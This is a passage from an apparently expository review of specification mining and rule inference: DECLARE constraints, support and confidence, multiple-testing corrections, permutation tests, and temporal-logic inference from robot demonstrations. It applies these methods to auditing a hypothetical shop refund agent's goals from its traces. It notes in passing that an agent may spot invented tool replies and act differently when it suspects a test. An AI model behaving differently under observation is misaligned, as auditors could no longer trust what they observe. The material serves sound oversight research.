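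Le Goues and Weimer suspected that miners did badly because they treated all code as equally reliable. They measured how often each line had changed, whether it had been copied and pasted, how readable it was and how often it would probably run, among other things. A regression on rules that people had already labelled real or false set the weight of each measure. Their miner returned 49 real rules and 107 false ones, or 69% false. A stricter setting returned 20 real rules and one false one, which gives the 5% figure. With only 21 rules, the true rate could be about 20%, and the stricter setting found fewer than a third as many real rules as the earlier miner that took errors into account.

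The large improvement came when the researchers used the measures to judge each candidate rule, with labelled examples to learn from. Giving the earlier miner only the most trustworthy quarter of the traces reduced its share of false rules only from 90% to 89%. To judge rules about agents' goals in the same way, an auditor would need some rules already known to reflect those goals and others known not to.

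The auditor would also have to be careful about which traces to discount. Giving less weight to doubtful code helps to find out what programmers ought to do, but an auditor wants to know what the agent actually does, and the doubtful runs may be the most informative. The measure for copied code would still apply to traces. Le Goues and Weimer argue that ten copies of a passage are not ten independent pieces of evidence for a rule, and the same is true of thirty replays of one scripted conversation.

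Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016), in *How Good Are the Specs?*, counted rule violations instead. They ran the tests of 200 open-source projects while monitoring 182 specifications that people had written from the documentation of Java's standard library and 17 that a miner had produced. A violation was a false alarm if it did not point to a real bug. False alarms made up 82.81% of the 652 violations they inspected for the hand-written specifications and 97.89% of the 200 they inspected for the mined ones. The inspections and bug reports took about 1,200 hours. The researchers found 95 bugs worth reporting, and developers had fixed 74 of them by publication.

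These rates sound much worse than the 26% of false rules that Nimmer and Ernst found for the queue with good tests. They also sound worse than the result of *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts* (Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer, 2009), which found one third of the inferred assertions "incorrect or irrelevant", according to *Testing Mined Specifications* (Gabel and Su, 2012).

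But most alarms can be false even when few rules are. Suppose a miner returns ten rules, nine of them correct. A working program seldom breaks a correct rule, so those nine might raise only two alarms, both for real bugs. If harmless code breaks the false rule 98 times, 90% of the rules are correct but 98% of the alarms are false. An auditor who wants to describe an agent needs to know the share of false rules, while one who plans to use the rules as a live monitor needs to know the share of false alarms, because someone has to check each alarm.

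The result for the hand-written specifications is perhaps more surprising, since no miner was involved. Some of these specifications were faulty, and Legunsen and colleagues reported several to the maintainers, but removing the bad ones did not solve the problem. In a later study, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues dropped 21 specifications they had found to be broken and monitored the other 161 in 18 larger and better-maintained projects. Of 742 violations, 85.95% were false alarms. Part of the reason is that sensible rules have harmless exceptions. For instance, a programmer should usually close an output stream after use, but closing some kinds of stream does nothing. So when an agent breaks a rule mined from its traces, an innocent explanation may be more likely than a change of goal, even if the rule is good.

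### Testing a rule by breaking it

Gabel and Su treat a specification as real if the program needs it to work correctly. If a miner reports that a program always calls a before b, their tool rewrites the program so that a runs after b, then runs the program's tests. The rule is false if the tests still pass, because the order was unnecessary, and probably real if they fail.

The tool changes as little as it can. It intercepts the first call, stores it with its inputs, and runs it as soon as doing so will break the rule. If the program needs the postponed call's return value before then, the tool substitutes a value of the right type from nearby in the code. In one example, postponing a "reset" step until after the "execute" step crashed the program, so that rule was real. In another, a program always set a file's "archive" attribute before its "symbolic link" attribute, but reversing the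 order made no difference.

Gabel and Su tried this on 7,848 rules from ten large Java programs:

| Result | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| The tool found no way to break the rule | 963 |
| The program failed before the second call, so the test was inconclusive | 1,845 |
| The tool broke the rule and the tests still passed | 4,303 |
| The tool broke the rule and the program crashed or failed its tests | 737 |

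Of the rules, 55% were unnecessary and only 9% looked real. Ordinary miners would probably do better, because Gabel and Su had switched off their miner's usual filters for unlikely rules. Programs followed many of the unnecessary rules very often, so frequency was a poor guide to whether a program needed a rule.

In 476 of the 737 cases, the program continued past both calls and failed its tests only later. For example, when the tool delayed saving changes to a search index until after the index had closed, it corrupted the index without any error message. If the tests had not examined the index, the tool would have wrongly rejected that rule. Gabel and Su checked 25 of the rejected rules by hand and found no mistakes, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 11%. The tool can also wrongly accept a rule if rearranging the calls causes unrelated damage that makes the tests fail.

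The 963 rules that the tool couldn't break resemble rules that a harness enforces. In one example, a procedure called getResult only calls another procedure, compute, so the two always run together and no programmer could separate them. Gabel and Su treat such rules as unimportant even when they are true.

The most direct equivalent for an agent would be for the harness to reorder its actions. When the shop's agent requests an identity check, the harness could return a fake "match", let the refund go through, and run the real check afterwards. If the shop's tests still pass, the order was unnecessary for what those tests measure. But this would not show whether the order matters to the agent, because the agent couldn't tell that anything unusual had happened.

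To learn about the agent's goals, the auditor has to let the agent discover that the rule was broken and give it a chance to respond. After the refund, the harness could report that the earlier match was an error and that the customer is someone else. An agent that aims to pay the right person should try to stop the payment or alert the staff, while an agent that only has a habit of checking first may close the ticket as usual. The auditor would first have to remove any instructions about mistaken payments from the prompt.

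This experiment is harder to run on an agent than on a Java program. Gabel and Su first ran each program's tests twice to check that its behaviour was repeatable enough for a comparison. A language model may respond differently each time it is given the same conversation, so the auditor has to compare rates over many runs. Suppose the shop's agent offers vouchers in 80% of conversations, and the auditor wants to know whether it offers fewer when the customer already has a discount. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%, the auditor would need about 80 conversations with the discount and 80 without. If the agent detects that a tool's reply is invented, it may also treat the conversation as a test and behave differently.

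## Business event logs and the statistics of spurious rules

Process miners usually work from a log that staff and computer systems produced in the course of their work, and they seldom have code to read or a program to break on purpose. Van der Aalst's *Process Discovery from Event Data* describes each entry in such a log as referring to an activity carried out at a particular time for a particular case, such as one patient or one traffic fine. No true model of the process exists to compare the mined rules with, and an analyst cannot rerun a day in a hospital with one step left out. Researchers in this field have therefore relied more on statistics to judge which rules to believe. Anyone who mines the logs of a deployed agent is in much the same position.

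### Flow diagrams and lists of constraints

A flow diagram can summarise a log by showing the routes that cases take. It suits routine work, but Maggi, Bose and van der Aalst, in *Efficient Discovery of Understandable Declarative Process Models from Event Logs*, note that real processes often turn out to be more variable than expected. In BPIC15, a public log of municipal casework, 97.6% of one municipality's 1,199 traces are distinct, so nearly every case took its own route. Cecconi, Augusto and Di Ciccio (2021), in *Detection of statistically significant differences between process variants through declarative rules*, found one diagram of this log too simple to be useful and another barely readable.

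The alternative is a list of constraints, which permits everything it does not forbid. A list can include the rule that refunds never precede identity checks without describing the rest of the conversation, whereas a flow diagram has to show every permitted route. However, a list does not show what a typical run looks like.

### Three DECLARE templates

DECLARE is a language of ready-made constraint templates, which a miner fills in with event labels. The table applies three of them to the shop, using the formulas in *Time to Reason* (2026):

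| Template | Formula | A run that satisfies it | A run that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response: a closed ticket follows every refund | G(refund → F close) | check, refund, close | check, refund, close, refund |
| Precedence: no refund comes before a check | (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund | lookup, check, refund | lookup, refund, check |
| Not co-existence: no run has both a refund and a voucher | F refund → ¬F voucher | check, refund, close | voucher, check, refund |

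The run that violates the response rule contains a closed ticket, but nothing follows the second refund. In the run that violates precedence, the check comes too late. Order doesn't matter for not co-existence. At least 40 of the shop's 100 runs must violate that rule by containing both a refund and a voucher, because 60 runs contain a refund and 80 contain a voucher.

Other templates are stricter or looser versions of these. "Chain response" requires the second event to come immediately after the first, while "responded existence" requires only that the second event occur somewhere in the run. "Succession" combines response with precedence.

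### Support, confidence and vacuous satisfaction

Most DECLARE rules have an if-then form, in which the "if" part is called the activator and the "then" part the target. In the identity rule, the activator is a refund and the target is an earlier check. A run without a refund satisfies the rule vacuously, because the rule never applied. *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2023) separates such runs from the rest by scoring a run −1 if it violates the rule, 0 if it satisfies the rule vacuously, and n if the activator occurred n times and the target held every time. If no run has more than one refund, the shop's log has sixty scores of 1, forty of 0 and none of −1.

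A mined rule is usually reported with two numbers, support and confidence. *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (Schönig, 2015) points out that each has two definitions in the literature. The figures below use the newer definitions, set out in *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues, 2023). Under these, support is how often the activator and the target hold together, and confidence is how often the target holds when the activator does. In the older definitions, support is the share of activations in which the target holds, and confidence is that share multiplied by the share of runs that contain an activation.

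For the identity rule in the shop's 100 runs, the results are:

| Definitions | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Newer, counting runs | 60 of 100 = 60% | 60 of 60 = 100% |
| Older | 60 of 60 = 100% | 100% × 60/100 = 60% |

A reader who didn't know that "confidence 60%" followed the older definition might think the agent skips the check in four out of ten refunds. Strictly, the 2023 paper counts events within each run and then averages over the runs. If every run had five events, support would be 12%, but confidence would still be 100%.

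If the log contained no refunds, the rule's confidence would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An undefined result is more useful than reporting that all 100 runs satisfy the rule, since they would also satisfy a rule that no refund comes before a phone call to the manager.

High confidence does not show that the two parts of a rule are related. Suppose that 45 of the shop's 60 runs with a refund also contain a voucher. The rule "if the agent pays a refund, it offers a voucher" then has a confidence of 75%. But the agent offers vouchers in 80% of all runs, so a voucher is slightly less likely in runs with a refund. Lift measures this association by dividing the rule's confidence by the target's overall rate. Here it is 0.75/0.80, or 0.94, and anything below 1 is a negative association. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, cite a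 benchmark dataset in which the top 197,183,686 rules by support and confidence were all negative associations.

Even when each rule in a list holds in most runs, very few runs may satisfy the whole list. If an auditor reports twenty rules that each hold in 95% of runs, and the exceptions are independent, only 36% of runs satisfy all twenty.

### How many rules pass by chance

A miner that fills every template with every combination of labels soon has a great many candidates. The example used by Yeshchenko, Di Ciccio and colleagues (2019), in *Comprehensive Process Drift Detection with Visual Analytics*, is a log of 150,370 Italian road fines, for which they count 1,584 possible constraints. The log has only 11 kinds of event. The same group's later paper, *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020), counts 3,424 constraints for a log of sepsis patients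 with 16 kinds of event. Both totals fit a set of 14 templates for ordered pairs of events and 4 for single events:

- Road fines: 14 × (11 × 10) + 4 × 11 = 1,584
- Sepsis: 14 × (16 × 15) + 4 × 16 = 3,424

Suppose none of the 1,584 constraints reflected anything real, and an analyst tested each at the usual 5% level, which means accepting a constraint if chance alone would produce a fit that good at most 5% of the time. On average, about 79 would pass. Overlap between constraints doesn't change this average, but overlapping constraints tend to pass or fail together, so one log might yield a handful of spurious constraints and another a few hundred. A cluster of related constraints could also look like several findings that support one another.

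With the same templates, the shop's five labels give 300 candidates, of which 15 would pass by chance. The datasets that Cho and colleagues built from language-model agents' traces had up to 42 labels, which would give 24,276 candidates and about 1,200 spurious rules. Finer labels let a miner express more rules, but they also increase the number that pass by chance.

### Corrections, held-out logs and redundant rules

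The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of candidate rules. For the road fines, a rule's p-value must then be no higher than about 0.00003. This keeps the probability of accepting even one spurious rule below 5%, no matter how the rules overlap.

The number of refunds needed to pass the test depends on the baseline rate. If a check would precede a refund half the time by chance, five refunds with a check first are enough to pass at the 5% level, because 0.5 to the power 5 is 0.03. Fifteen are enough after correcting for 1,584 candidates. But if the baseline rate is 95%, perhaps because the agent opens nearly every conversation with a check, the shop's sixty refunds only just pass at the 5% level. Correcting for the shop's 300 candidates raises the requirement to 170 refunds.

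Hämäläinen and Webb describe several less severe corrections. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of spurious rules among those accepted. To keep that share to at most 5%, it sorts the m candidates by p-value, the probability that chance would produce a fit at least as good. It then accepts the first k rules, where k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/m. For example, if the fortieth-smallest of 1,584 p-values is 0.001, the method accepts at least forty rules, because 40 × 0.05/1,584 is about 0.0013. About one in twenty of the accepted rules may be spurious. The guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways, and a version without that condition would be about eight times stricter here.

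The Benjamini–Hochberg method is probably better for an auditor who plans to follow up each rule with an experiment, because that auditor can tolerate a few spurious rules. Bonferroni makes more sense if a single rule could lead a company to withdraw an agent.

Auditors can also search for rules in one part of the log and test them in the rest. Only the rules chosen for testing then count towards the correction. If the shop's auditor mined 50 runs and picked ten rules, each would need a p-value of at most 0.005 in the other 50, instead of 0.00017 for all 300 candidates. However, each half has fewer runs. By the 3/n bound, thirty clean refunds are consistent with a skip rate of up to about 10%, compared with 5% for sixty. A rare pattern may also fall entirely into one half.

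Testing rules on held-out runs does not expose those that come from how the log was collected. The spurious £50 limit on refunds would also pass the second test if neither half contained a purchase over £50. Replays of the same scripted conversation also need to stay in one half, because otherwise the test set would contain near copies of the runs used to mine the rules.

A list of rules can be misleadingly long even when every rule is real. If the agent checks identity immediately before every refund, a miner can report chain precedence, ordinary precedence and responded existence as separate rules, though the first implies the other two. Miners usually keep the strictest rule and delete those it implies, but some repetition can remain. If every run starts with a check, the miner can report separately that a check precedes every refund, every voucher and every closed ticket, and none of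 these three rules implies another. The auditor would do better to report only that every run starts with a check.

### Testing a difference by shuffling

Cecconi, Augusto and Di Ciccio's method looks for rules that hold more often in one group of traces than in another. It works as follows:

1. A miner finds rules in each group separately, and the method merges the two lists.
2. For each rule, it calculates the confidence in both groups and the difference between them. In the sepsis log, a lactic acid test followed 83% of emergency-room triages for patients aged 70 or over, but 53% for those aged 35 or under, a difference of 30 percentage points.
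3. It drops rules whose confidence differs by less than one point, along with redundant rules.
4. It pools all the traces, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates every difference. It does this 1,000 times.
5. The p-value of a rule is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. The method keeps rules with a p-value of at most 0.01 and reports them as English sentences, largest difference first.

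The fourth step works because, if the groups behave alike, it should make no difference which group a trace belongs to. Suppose the shop's agent offers vouchers in 80 of 100 runs with one prompt and 60 of 100 with another. Only about 3 shuffles in 1,000 would produce a gap of 20 or more, so the prompt probably matters. If the counts were 80 and 70 instead, about 14% of shuffles would produce a gap of 10 or more, which is too often to rule out chance.

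The third step reverses the usual treatment of redundant rules by keeping the looser one when a strict rule and a looser rule that it implies have the same confidence in at least one group. For instance, the strict rule that sepsis triage and intravenous antibiotics alternate, triage first, had a confidence of 82% for the older patients and 49% for the younger. The looser rule that patients who go through triage receive antibiotics at some point had the same confidence in each group. So the groups differed in whether patients got antibiotics at all, and reporting the strict rule would have drawn attention to the order of events, which was the same in both.

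The researchers tried the method on four public logs:

| Log | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 678 patients aged 70 or over | 76 patients aged 35 or under |
| Road fines | 21,243 fines of 50 or more | 129,127 fines below 50 |
| BPIC13 | 553 traces from company A2 | 4,417 traces from company C |
| BPIC15 | 1,199 traces from municipality 1 | 831 traces from municipality 2 |

For the sepsis log, the published output has twelve sentences but only three separate findings. Admission to normal care was 37.4 percentage points more common among the older patients, intravenous antibiotics 33.9 points and intravenous liquid 31.2 points. The other nine sentences restate these with a condition attached, such as "if ER Registration occurs", and so add nothing if nearly every patient goes through registration. For BPIC15, the top ten sentences name activities such as "01_HOOFD_456",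 which mean little to an outsider. Analysing that log took under six minutes. A tool that draws diagrams took 82 minutes, and a third tool had not finished after three hours.

This evaluation showed that the method is fast and its output fairly readable, but not how many of the differences were real, because nobody knew which ones were. Cecconi and colleagues left correction for multiple tests to future work. At a significance level of 0.01, one in a hundred rules with no real difference will pass. That would be 34 if all 3,424 candidates for the sepsis log reached the test, but earlier steps remove some of them. The main sepsis findings are probably real, because a gap of 34 points between groups of this size is nearly seven times what shuffling typically produces.

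Adding a Bonferroni correction would not be straightforward. The count of matching shuffles starts at one, so with 1,000 shuffles no p-value can fall below 0.001, and no rule could pass a 1% test corrected for more than ten candidates. Westfall and Young's procedure, which Hämäläinen and Webb describe, makes better use of the same shuffles. For each shuffle, the analyst records the smallest p-value among all the rules, then accepts a rule only if its p-value on the real data is lower than nearly all of those minimums. This accounts for overlap between rules automatically, but it needs a test statistic fine enough to avoid many ties.

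In very large logs, by contrast, even small differences can be statistically significant. With 150,370 fines, a difference of one percentage point is significant at the 0.01 level for almost any rule that applies once to every fine. The test is then little help in judging which differences matter, so an analyst has to look at their size.

### Comparing two agents, or one agent in two conditions

A single list of rules from the shop's log mixes the effects of the model, the prompt, the harness and the customers. A comparison can hold most of these fixed. If the auditor gives two models the same prompt, tools and simulated customers, a rule that the refund tool enforces will hold equally for both and won't appear as a difference. Any real differences that remain must come from the models. If the auditor instead keeps the model and removes one instruction, the differences show the effect of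 that instruction.

In the hospital data, older patients may be more seriously ill when they arrive, so the gap in antibiotics does not show that doctors treat people differently because of their age. An auditor can avoid this problem by randomly assigning simulated customers to the two conditions.

Confidence can miss a change in behaviour because it covers only the runs in which the activator occurs. Suppose that without the instruction to check identity, the agent starts to refuse every refund that would need an awkward check and pays only those with easy checks. The rule would keep a confidence of 100% in both conditions, although the agent's behaviour had changed considerably. The auditor should therefore also compare how often refunds occur in each condition. If the runs are replays of a few scripts, the shuffling should move all the replays of a script together, or they will count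 as independent evidence.

Comparing two agents doesn't reveal what they have in common, such as a shared goal or a shared mistake like the misread dates. The comparison may also find no difference only because the auditor had too few runs, as with the drop from 80 vouchers to 70.

Comparing full lists of rules also improves the test in which an auditor removes vouchers to see what the agent offers instead. An auditor who checks only for free delivery would miss an agent that starts apologising at length or passing customers to a colleague. Mining rules from the runs with and without vouchers, then testing every difference, can reveal a substitute the auditor didn't anticipate, provided the event labels distinguish it from an ordinary message.

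## Experiments with robots and planners whose task is known

Researchers set the task themselves when they experiment with a robot on a simulated grid or a program that plans moves in a game. They can therefore compare the mined rule with the right answer, which analysts of business logs cannot do. Most of the methods tested this way use logic-based inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a temporal rule that the agent seems to be trying to satisfy.

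### A score against random actions

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues turn the baseline rate into a score. Suppose an agent satisfies a rule in a fraction p of n runs, and an agent that chose its actions at random in the same environment would satisfy it in a fraction b. If p is at least b, the rule's score is

n × [p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed rate and the baseline rate. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The derivation goes roughly as follows:

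1. Assume that the agent satisfies the rule with probability p, and assume nothing else about its behaviour. Many probability distributions over runs fit this description. The method picks the one with maximum entropy, which is the one that commits to the least beyond p. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) applies the same principle to reward functions, where infinitely many could explain the same behaviour.
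2. A run either satisfies the rule or breaks it, so this distribution has a simple form. Take the probability that random actions would produce the run, then multiply it by p/b if the run satisfies the rule and by (1 − p)/(1 − b) if it doesn't.
3. Multiply these probabilities over n independent runs and take the logarithm. Apart from a term that is the same for every rule, this leaves ln(p/b) for each run that satisfies the rule and ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)) for each run that breaks it.
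4. Set p to the observed rate. Then np runs satisfy the rule and n(1 − p) break it, which gives the score.

The score is therefore the logarithm of how many times more probable the recorded runs are for an agent that satisfies the rule at rate p than for one that acts at random. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The researchers assumed that p is at least b, meaning that the agent does at least as well as chance at whatever it is trying to do. This condition does not follow from the derivation, but without it every rule would have the same score as its opposite. It is a mild version of the assumption of competence, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be inferred from observation alone.

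Suppose that a random agent in the shop would close the ticket in 95% of runs and offer a voucher in 10%. The 100 recorded runs then give these scores:

| Rule | Observed rate | Baseline rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes the ticket | 98% | 95% | 1.2 nats |
| The agent offers a voucher | 80% | 10% | 136 nats |

A score of 1.2 nats means that the runs are only about 3.4 times as probable for an agent that closes tickets at the observed rate as for a random one. For the voucher rule, the factor has 60 digits. The voucher rule is much better evidence that the agent is pursuing something, even though the agent broke it twenty times and the ticket rule only twice. An agent with no aims would also close nearly every ticket, but it would seldom offer a voucher.

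The score also accounts for the harness, because the imagined random agent uses the same tools. If the refund tool rejects refunds issued without an identity check, a random agent never issues one either. The baseline for the identity rule is then 100%, so the rule scores zero even though the agent never breaks it.

Comparing the agent with one that acts at random doesn't show how much of its behaviour comes from instructions, because a random agent ignores its prompt. The score would still be 136 if the shop had told its agent to offer vouchers to most customers. To measure the instruction's effect, an auditor could use the same model without the instruction as the baseline. If that model still offered vouchers in 78% of runs, the score would drop to about 0.1 nats, and the instruction would explain hardly any of the behaviour. If it offered them in only 10%, the instruction would explain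 nearly all of it.

The score also depends on how random behavior is defined. A baseline of 10% fits a random agent that picks one of ten tools once per run. A random agent that picked five times would offer at least one voucher in 41% of runs, and the score would fall from 136 to 32 with no change in the real agent's behavior. An agent that types free-form commands has no obvious list of actions to choose from at random.

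### Five demonstrations on a grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the score on their grid of coloured tiles. The robot already had a rule to reach a charger and avoid lava. A person then gave five demonstrations to convey that, after stepping in water, the robot must also dry off on a brown tile before it recharges.

The candidates were 930 rules about the four tile colours. The program computed a rule's baseline exactly by counting the move sequences that satisfy it, which took 0.4 seconds on average. If one rule implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter rule has the lower baseline and so the higher score. The search used this fact to save time and needed only 172 baselines. After about 95 seconds it returned exactly the intended rule, that whenever the robot is on a charger and has ever been in water, it has dried off since it was last in water.

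The robot can join this rule to the one it already had with an "and". The combined rule forbids lava on any grid, whereas the reward function led the robot through lava after a charging tile was removed.

The search was easier because the true rule was among the 930 candidates and the researchers supplied the other half of the robot's task in advance. The demonstrator also had a reason to be informative. "Never step in water" is stricter than "do not recharge while wet", so it would have scored higher if all five demonstrations had avoided water. A teacher can walk through water on purpose to rule out the stricter rule, but an agent doing its ordinary work may never do so.

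A preference for strict rules also needs a limit. If the candidates included a bare list of the runs in the log, that list would rank above every rule of interest, because random actions would almost never reproduce those exact runs.

### Bad luck and partial rules

The score is flawed when chance affects the outcome, because it treats everything that happens in a run as the agent's choice. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, give the example of an agent that heads for a charger but fails because the wind pushes it off course, though a person watching would still see what it was trying to do. Under the original score, the true task ranked below every alternative they tried, including the empty rule "true".

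The new method works backwards from the end of the run. At each point it averages over what the environment might do next, and it models the agent as favouring actions more likely to satisfy the rule. It adjusts the strength of this preference until the predicted success rate matches a given one. A good choice then counts in a rule's favour even if bad luck spoils the result. Given the same failed run, this method rated the true task more than three times as likely as any of the alternatives.

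If the shop's voucher tool often crashed, a log of successful calls would contain few vouchers, and the original score would suggest that the agent doesn't care about them. The newer method would need both a log that includes the failed attempts and an estimate of how often the tool crashes.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also gave the method six demonstrations of the full recharging task, one of which failed because the robot kept slipping. They scored the whole task and its parts by how much more probable each made the demonstrations than random actions would, again as a natural logarithm:

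| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| No rule (random actions) | 0 |
| Reach a charger and avoid lava | 4 |
| Reach a charger | 5 |
| Reach a charger and do not recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three requirements | 27 |

The full task scores clearly best, but two of its three parts score worse alone than no rule at all. "Avoid lava" scores badly, probably because an agent with no other aim would keep well away from lava, while the route to a charger may pass close to it. An auditor who scored rules one at a time, as miners of business logs usually do, would have discarded a real part of the robot's task.

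Scoring every combination of rules soon becomes impossible. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to choose which combinations to score and what probability to assign each rule before seeing any data. They consider good prior probabilities essential to avoid overfitting.

### Habits that look like requirements

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, make the prior explicit. Their rules combine three kinds of clauses: something always holds, something eventually happens, or one thing happens before another. The prior includes each possible "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8, and a random procedure generates the orderings.

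The likelihood favours rules that exclude more. Each extra clause doubles the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the whole rule, while breaking the rule heavily reduces it. When the researchers tried a likelihood without the doubling, the method tended to favour simple rules that fitted every demonstration and conveyed little. The method outputs a set of rules with their probabilities, so a user can see how uncertain the answer is.

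In one test, six participants gave 71 demonstrations of laying a dinner table while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and eight pieces of tableware. The true task was to keep both wrists away from a centrepiece, put out the pieces the meal required, and place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl.

With one prior over orderings, the true rule was among the five most probable in every case. With another, which favoured longer chains of orderings, the most probable rule after all 71 demonstrations had an extra clause requiring the fork to be placed before the spoon. Nobody had required this order, but the participants broke it in only four demonstrations.

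The participants seem to have placed the fork first out of habit, but scoring their behavior against random actions would not have shown that it was only a habit. If random actions would put the fork first half the time, doing so in 67 of 71 demonstrations scores about 34 nats. More demonstrations from the same six people would probably have raised the score further. Testing whether the order mattered to them would have required an intervention, such as handing them the spoon first.

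Detours can provide another clue to what a task requires. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, assume that a demonstrator tries to limit something, such as distance or effort, while meeting the task's requirements. If a robot makes a detour through one region on its way to another, the detour is evidence of a requirement, because without one the robot would have gone straight there. Placing the fork first takes about as much effort as placing the spoon first, so this reasoning does not support the extra clause.

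By the same reasoning, if the shop's agent makes six extra tool calls to confirm who a customer is, that is better evidence of a goal than a check that takes one call. But the argument works only if the agent avoids needless effort, because a model that often makes pointless tool calls would appear to have many requirements it doesn't have.

### Expert rules with open thresholds

An expert often knows roughly what an agent should do but not the exact numbers. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) presents XPOMCP, a method that uses this rough knowledge to analyse a planner called POMCP. POMCP chooses each action by simulating many possible futures. It produces no general policy that someone could read, but its traces record its beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to things it cannot observe.

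XPOMCP works in four steps:

1. The expert writes a rule with open thresholds, such as "move fast when the probability of a clear path is at least x", and may add limits, such as x ≥ 0.9.
2. A solver finds the thresholds that make the rule agree with as many recorded decisions as possible.
3. For each decision that still breaks the rule, the program measures how far the planner's beliefs were from the nearest beliefs, in a random sample, that would have fitted the rule.
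4. It flags the decision if that distance exceeds a cutoff. A short distance suggests that the rule is only approximate, while a long one suggests that something went wrong.

The researchers tested this on Tiger, a standard game with two doors. The player gains 10 points for opening the door that hides a treasure and loses 100 for opening the one that hides a tiger. The player can give up one point to listen for the tiger, but hears it from the wrong side 15% of the time. The planner has a setting for the difference between the best and worst rewards, which should be 110. The researchers deliberately set it too low, so the planner sometimes stopped exploring too early and chose a wrong action. They recorded fifty traces of 1,000 plays for each value of the setting. Tiger is small enough to solve exactly, so they knew which decisions were wrong.

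They compared XPOMCP with isolation forest, a general-purpose program that looks for data points unlike the rest. The last two columns give the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. It combines the share of flagged decisions that were errors with the share of errors that the method flagged.

| Setting (correct value 110) | Share of decisions that were wrong | XPOMCP | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
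| 85 | 0.04% | 0.979 | 0.020 |
| 65 | 2% | 0.999 | 0.771 |
| 40 | 24% | 0.980 | 0.437 |

Isolation forest relies on errors being rare, so it did poorly when a quarter of the decisions were wrong. With very few errors, it raised too many false alarms. XPOMCP did well throughout, but it was given an expert's rule that the two doors should be treated alike and that the planner should open one only when more than 90% sure. Isolation forest received no such information. The researchers also chose the cutoffs using five traces whose errors they already knew, and they compared XPOMCP with no detector other than isolation forest.

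The fitted thresholds can be informative in themselves. In one trace from the worst setting, the planner's rule was to listen when its confidence was at most 84.7% and to open a door when it was at least 96.6%. The gap follows from Bayes' rule, since a player who starts from even odds is 85% sure of the tiger's position after hearing it once and 97% sure after hearing it again from the same side. The rule therefore amounts to waiting until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other.

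The second test used a simulated robot, again with a faulty setting, that had to choose its speed along a path with hidden obstacles. Of 3,500 decisions, 33 violated the fitted rule for moving fast, and XPOMCP flagged four of these. In the most extreme case, the robot moved fast while assigning about equal probabilities to a clear path, light obstruction and heavy obstruction. This problem was too large to solve exactly, so the researchers had to judge the flagged decisions by hand.

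An expert auditing a language-model agent could leave thresholds open in the same way, writing "the agent asks a human before refunding more than x pounds" and letting a solver find x. But the agent's trace contains no numerical beliefs, so the rule would have to rely on what the agent observed. The expert would also have to work out why a decision was flagged. In Tiger, the planner made mistakes while pursuing a known reward, but a language-model agent's decision could be flagged because the agent had a different goal or because the expert expected the wrong thing.

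### Rules that separate two groups of policies

A policy acting in an unpredictable environment will satisfy a rule in some runs and break it in others. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) therefore attaches a probability to each rule, as in "with a probability above 0.9, the agent eventually delivers the coffee". Its tool, PriTL, takes a group of desirable policies and a group of undesirable ones, and looks for the shortest such rule that every desirable policy satisfies and no undesirable policy does.

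PriTL tries temporal formulas from short to long and calculates the exact probability that each policy satisfies each formula. It then compares the lowest probability in the desirable group with the highest in the undesirable group. If the first exceeds the second by more than 0.05, PriTL returns the formula with a threshold halfway between them. It can also join formulas with "and" or "or" when no single formula separates the groups.

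Roy and colleagues trained policies for different tasks on a slippery frozen lake with two campsites, A and B, and several holes. Four of their five comparisons were:

| Task of the desirable policies | Task of the undesirable policies | Rule that PriTL returned |
|---|---|---|
| Reach A and avoid holes | Reach A | Avoids holes, with a probability above 0.76 |
| Reach A and avoid holes | Either reach A or avoid holes | Falls into no hole before reaching A, and does reach it, with a probability above 0.76 |
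| Reach A, stay there and avoid holes | Reach A and avoid holes | Ends up staying at A, with a probability above 0.49 |
| Reach A and B and avoid holes | Reach only one of them and avoid holes | Reaches A with a probability above 0.5, and B with one above 0.99 |

The searches took between 2 and 24 seconds. Each rule describes a real difference between the groups but, like any comparison between agents, leaves out what the groups have in common. For example, the rule in the first row omits the campsite, although reaching it is half of what the desirable policies learned to do.

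The preference for short rules can also hide part of the difference between desirable and undesirable policies. In another test, the task was to visit A and then B, and the undesirable policies were half-trained and often failed. From ten policies, PriTL learned only that the desirable ones reach B. From larger samples of up to sixty, it learned that they reach both A and B, but never that they reach A first.

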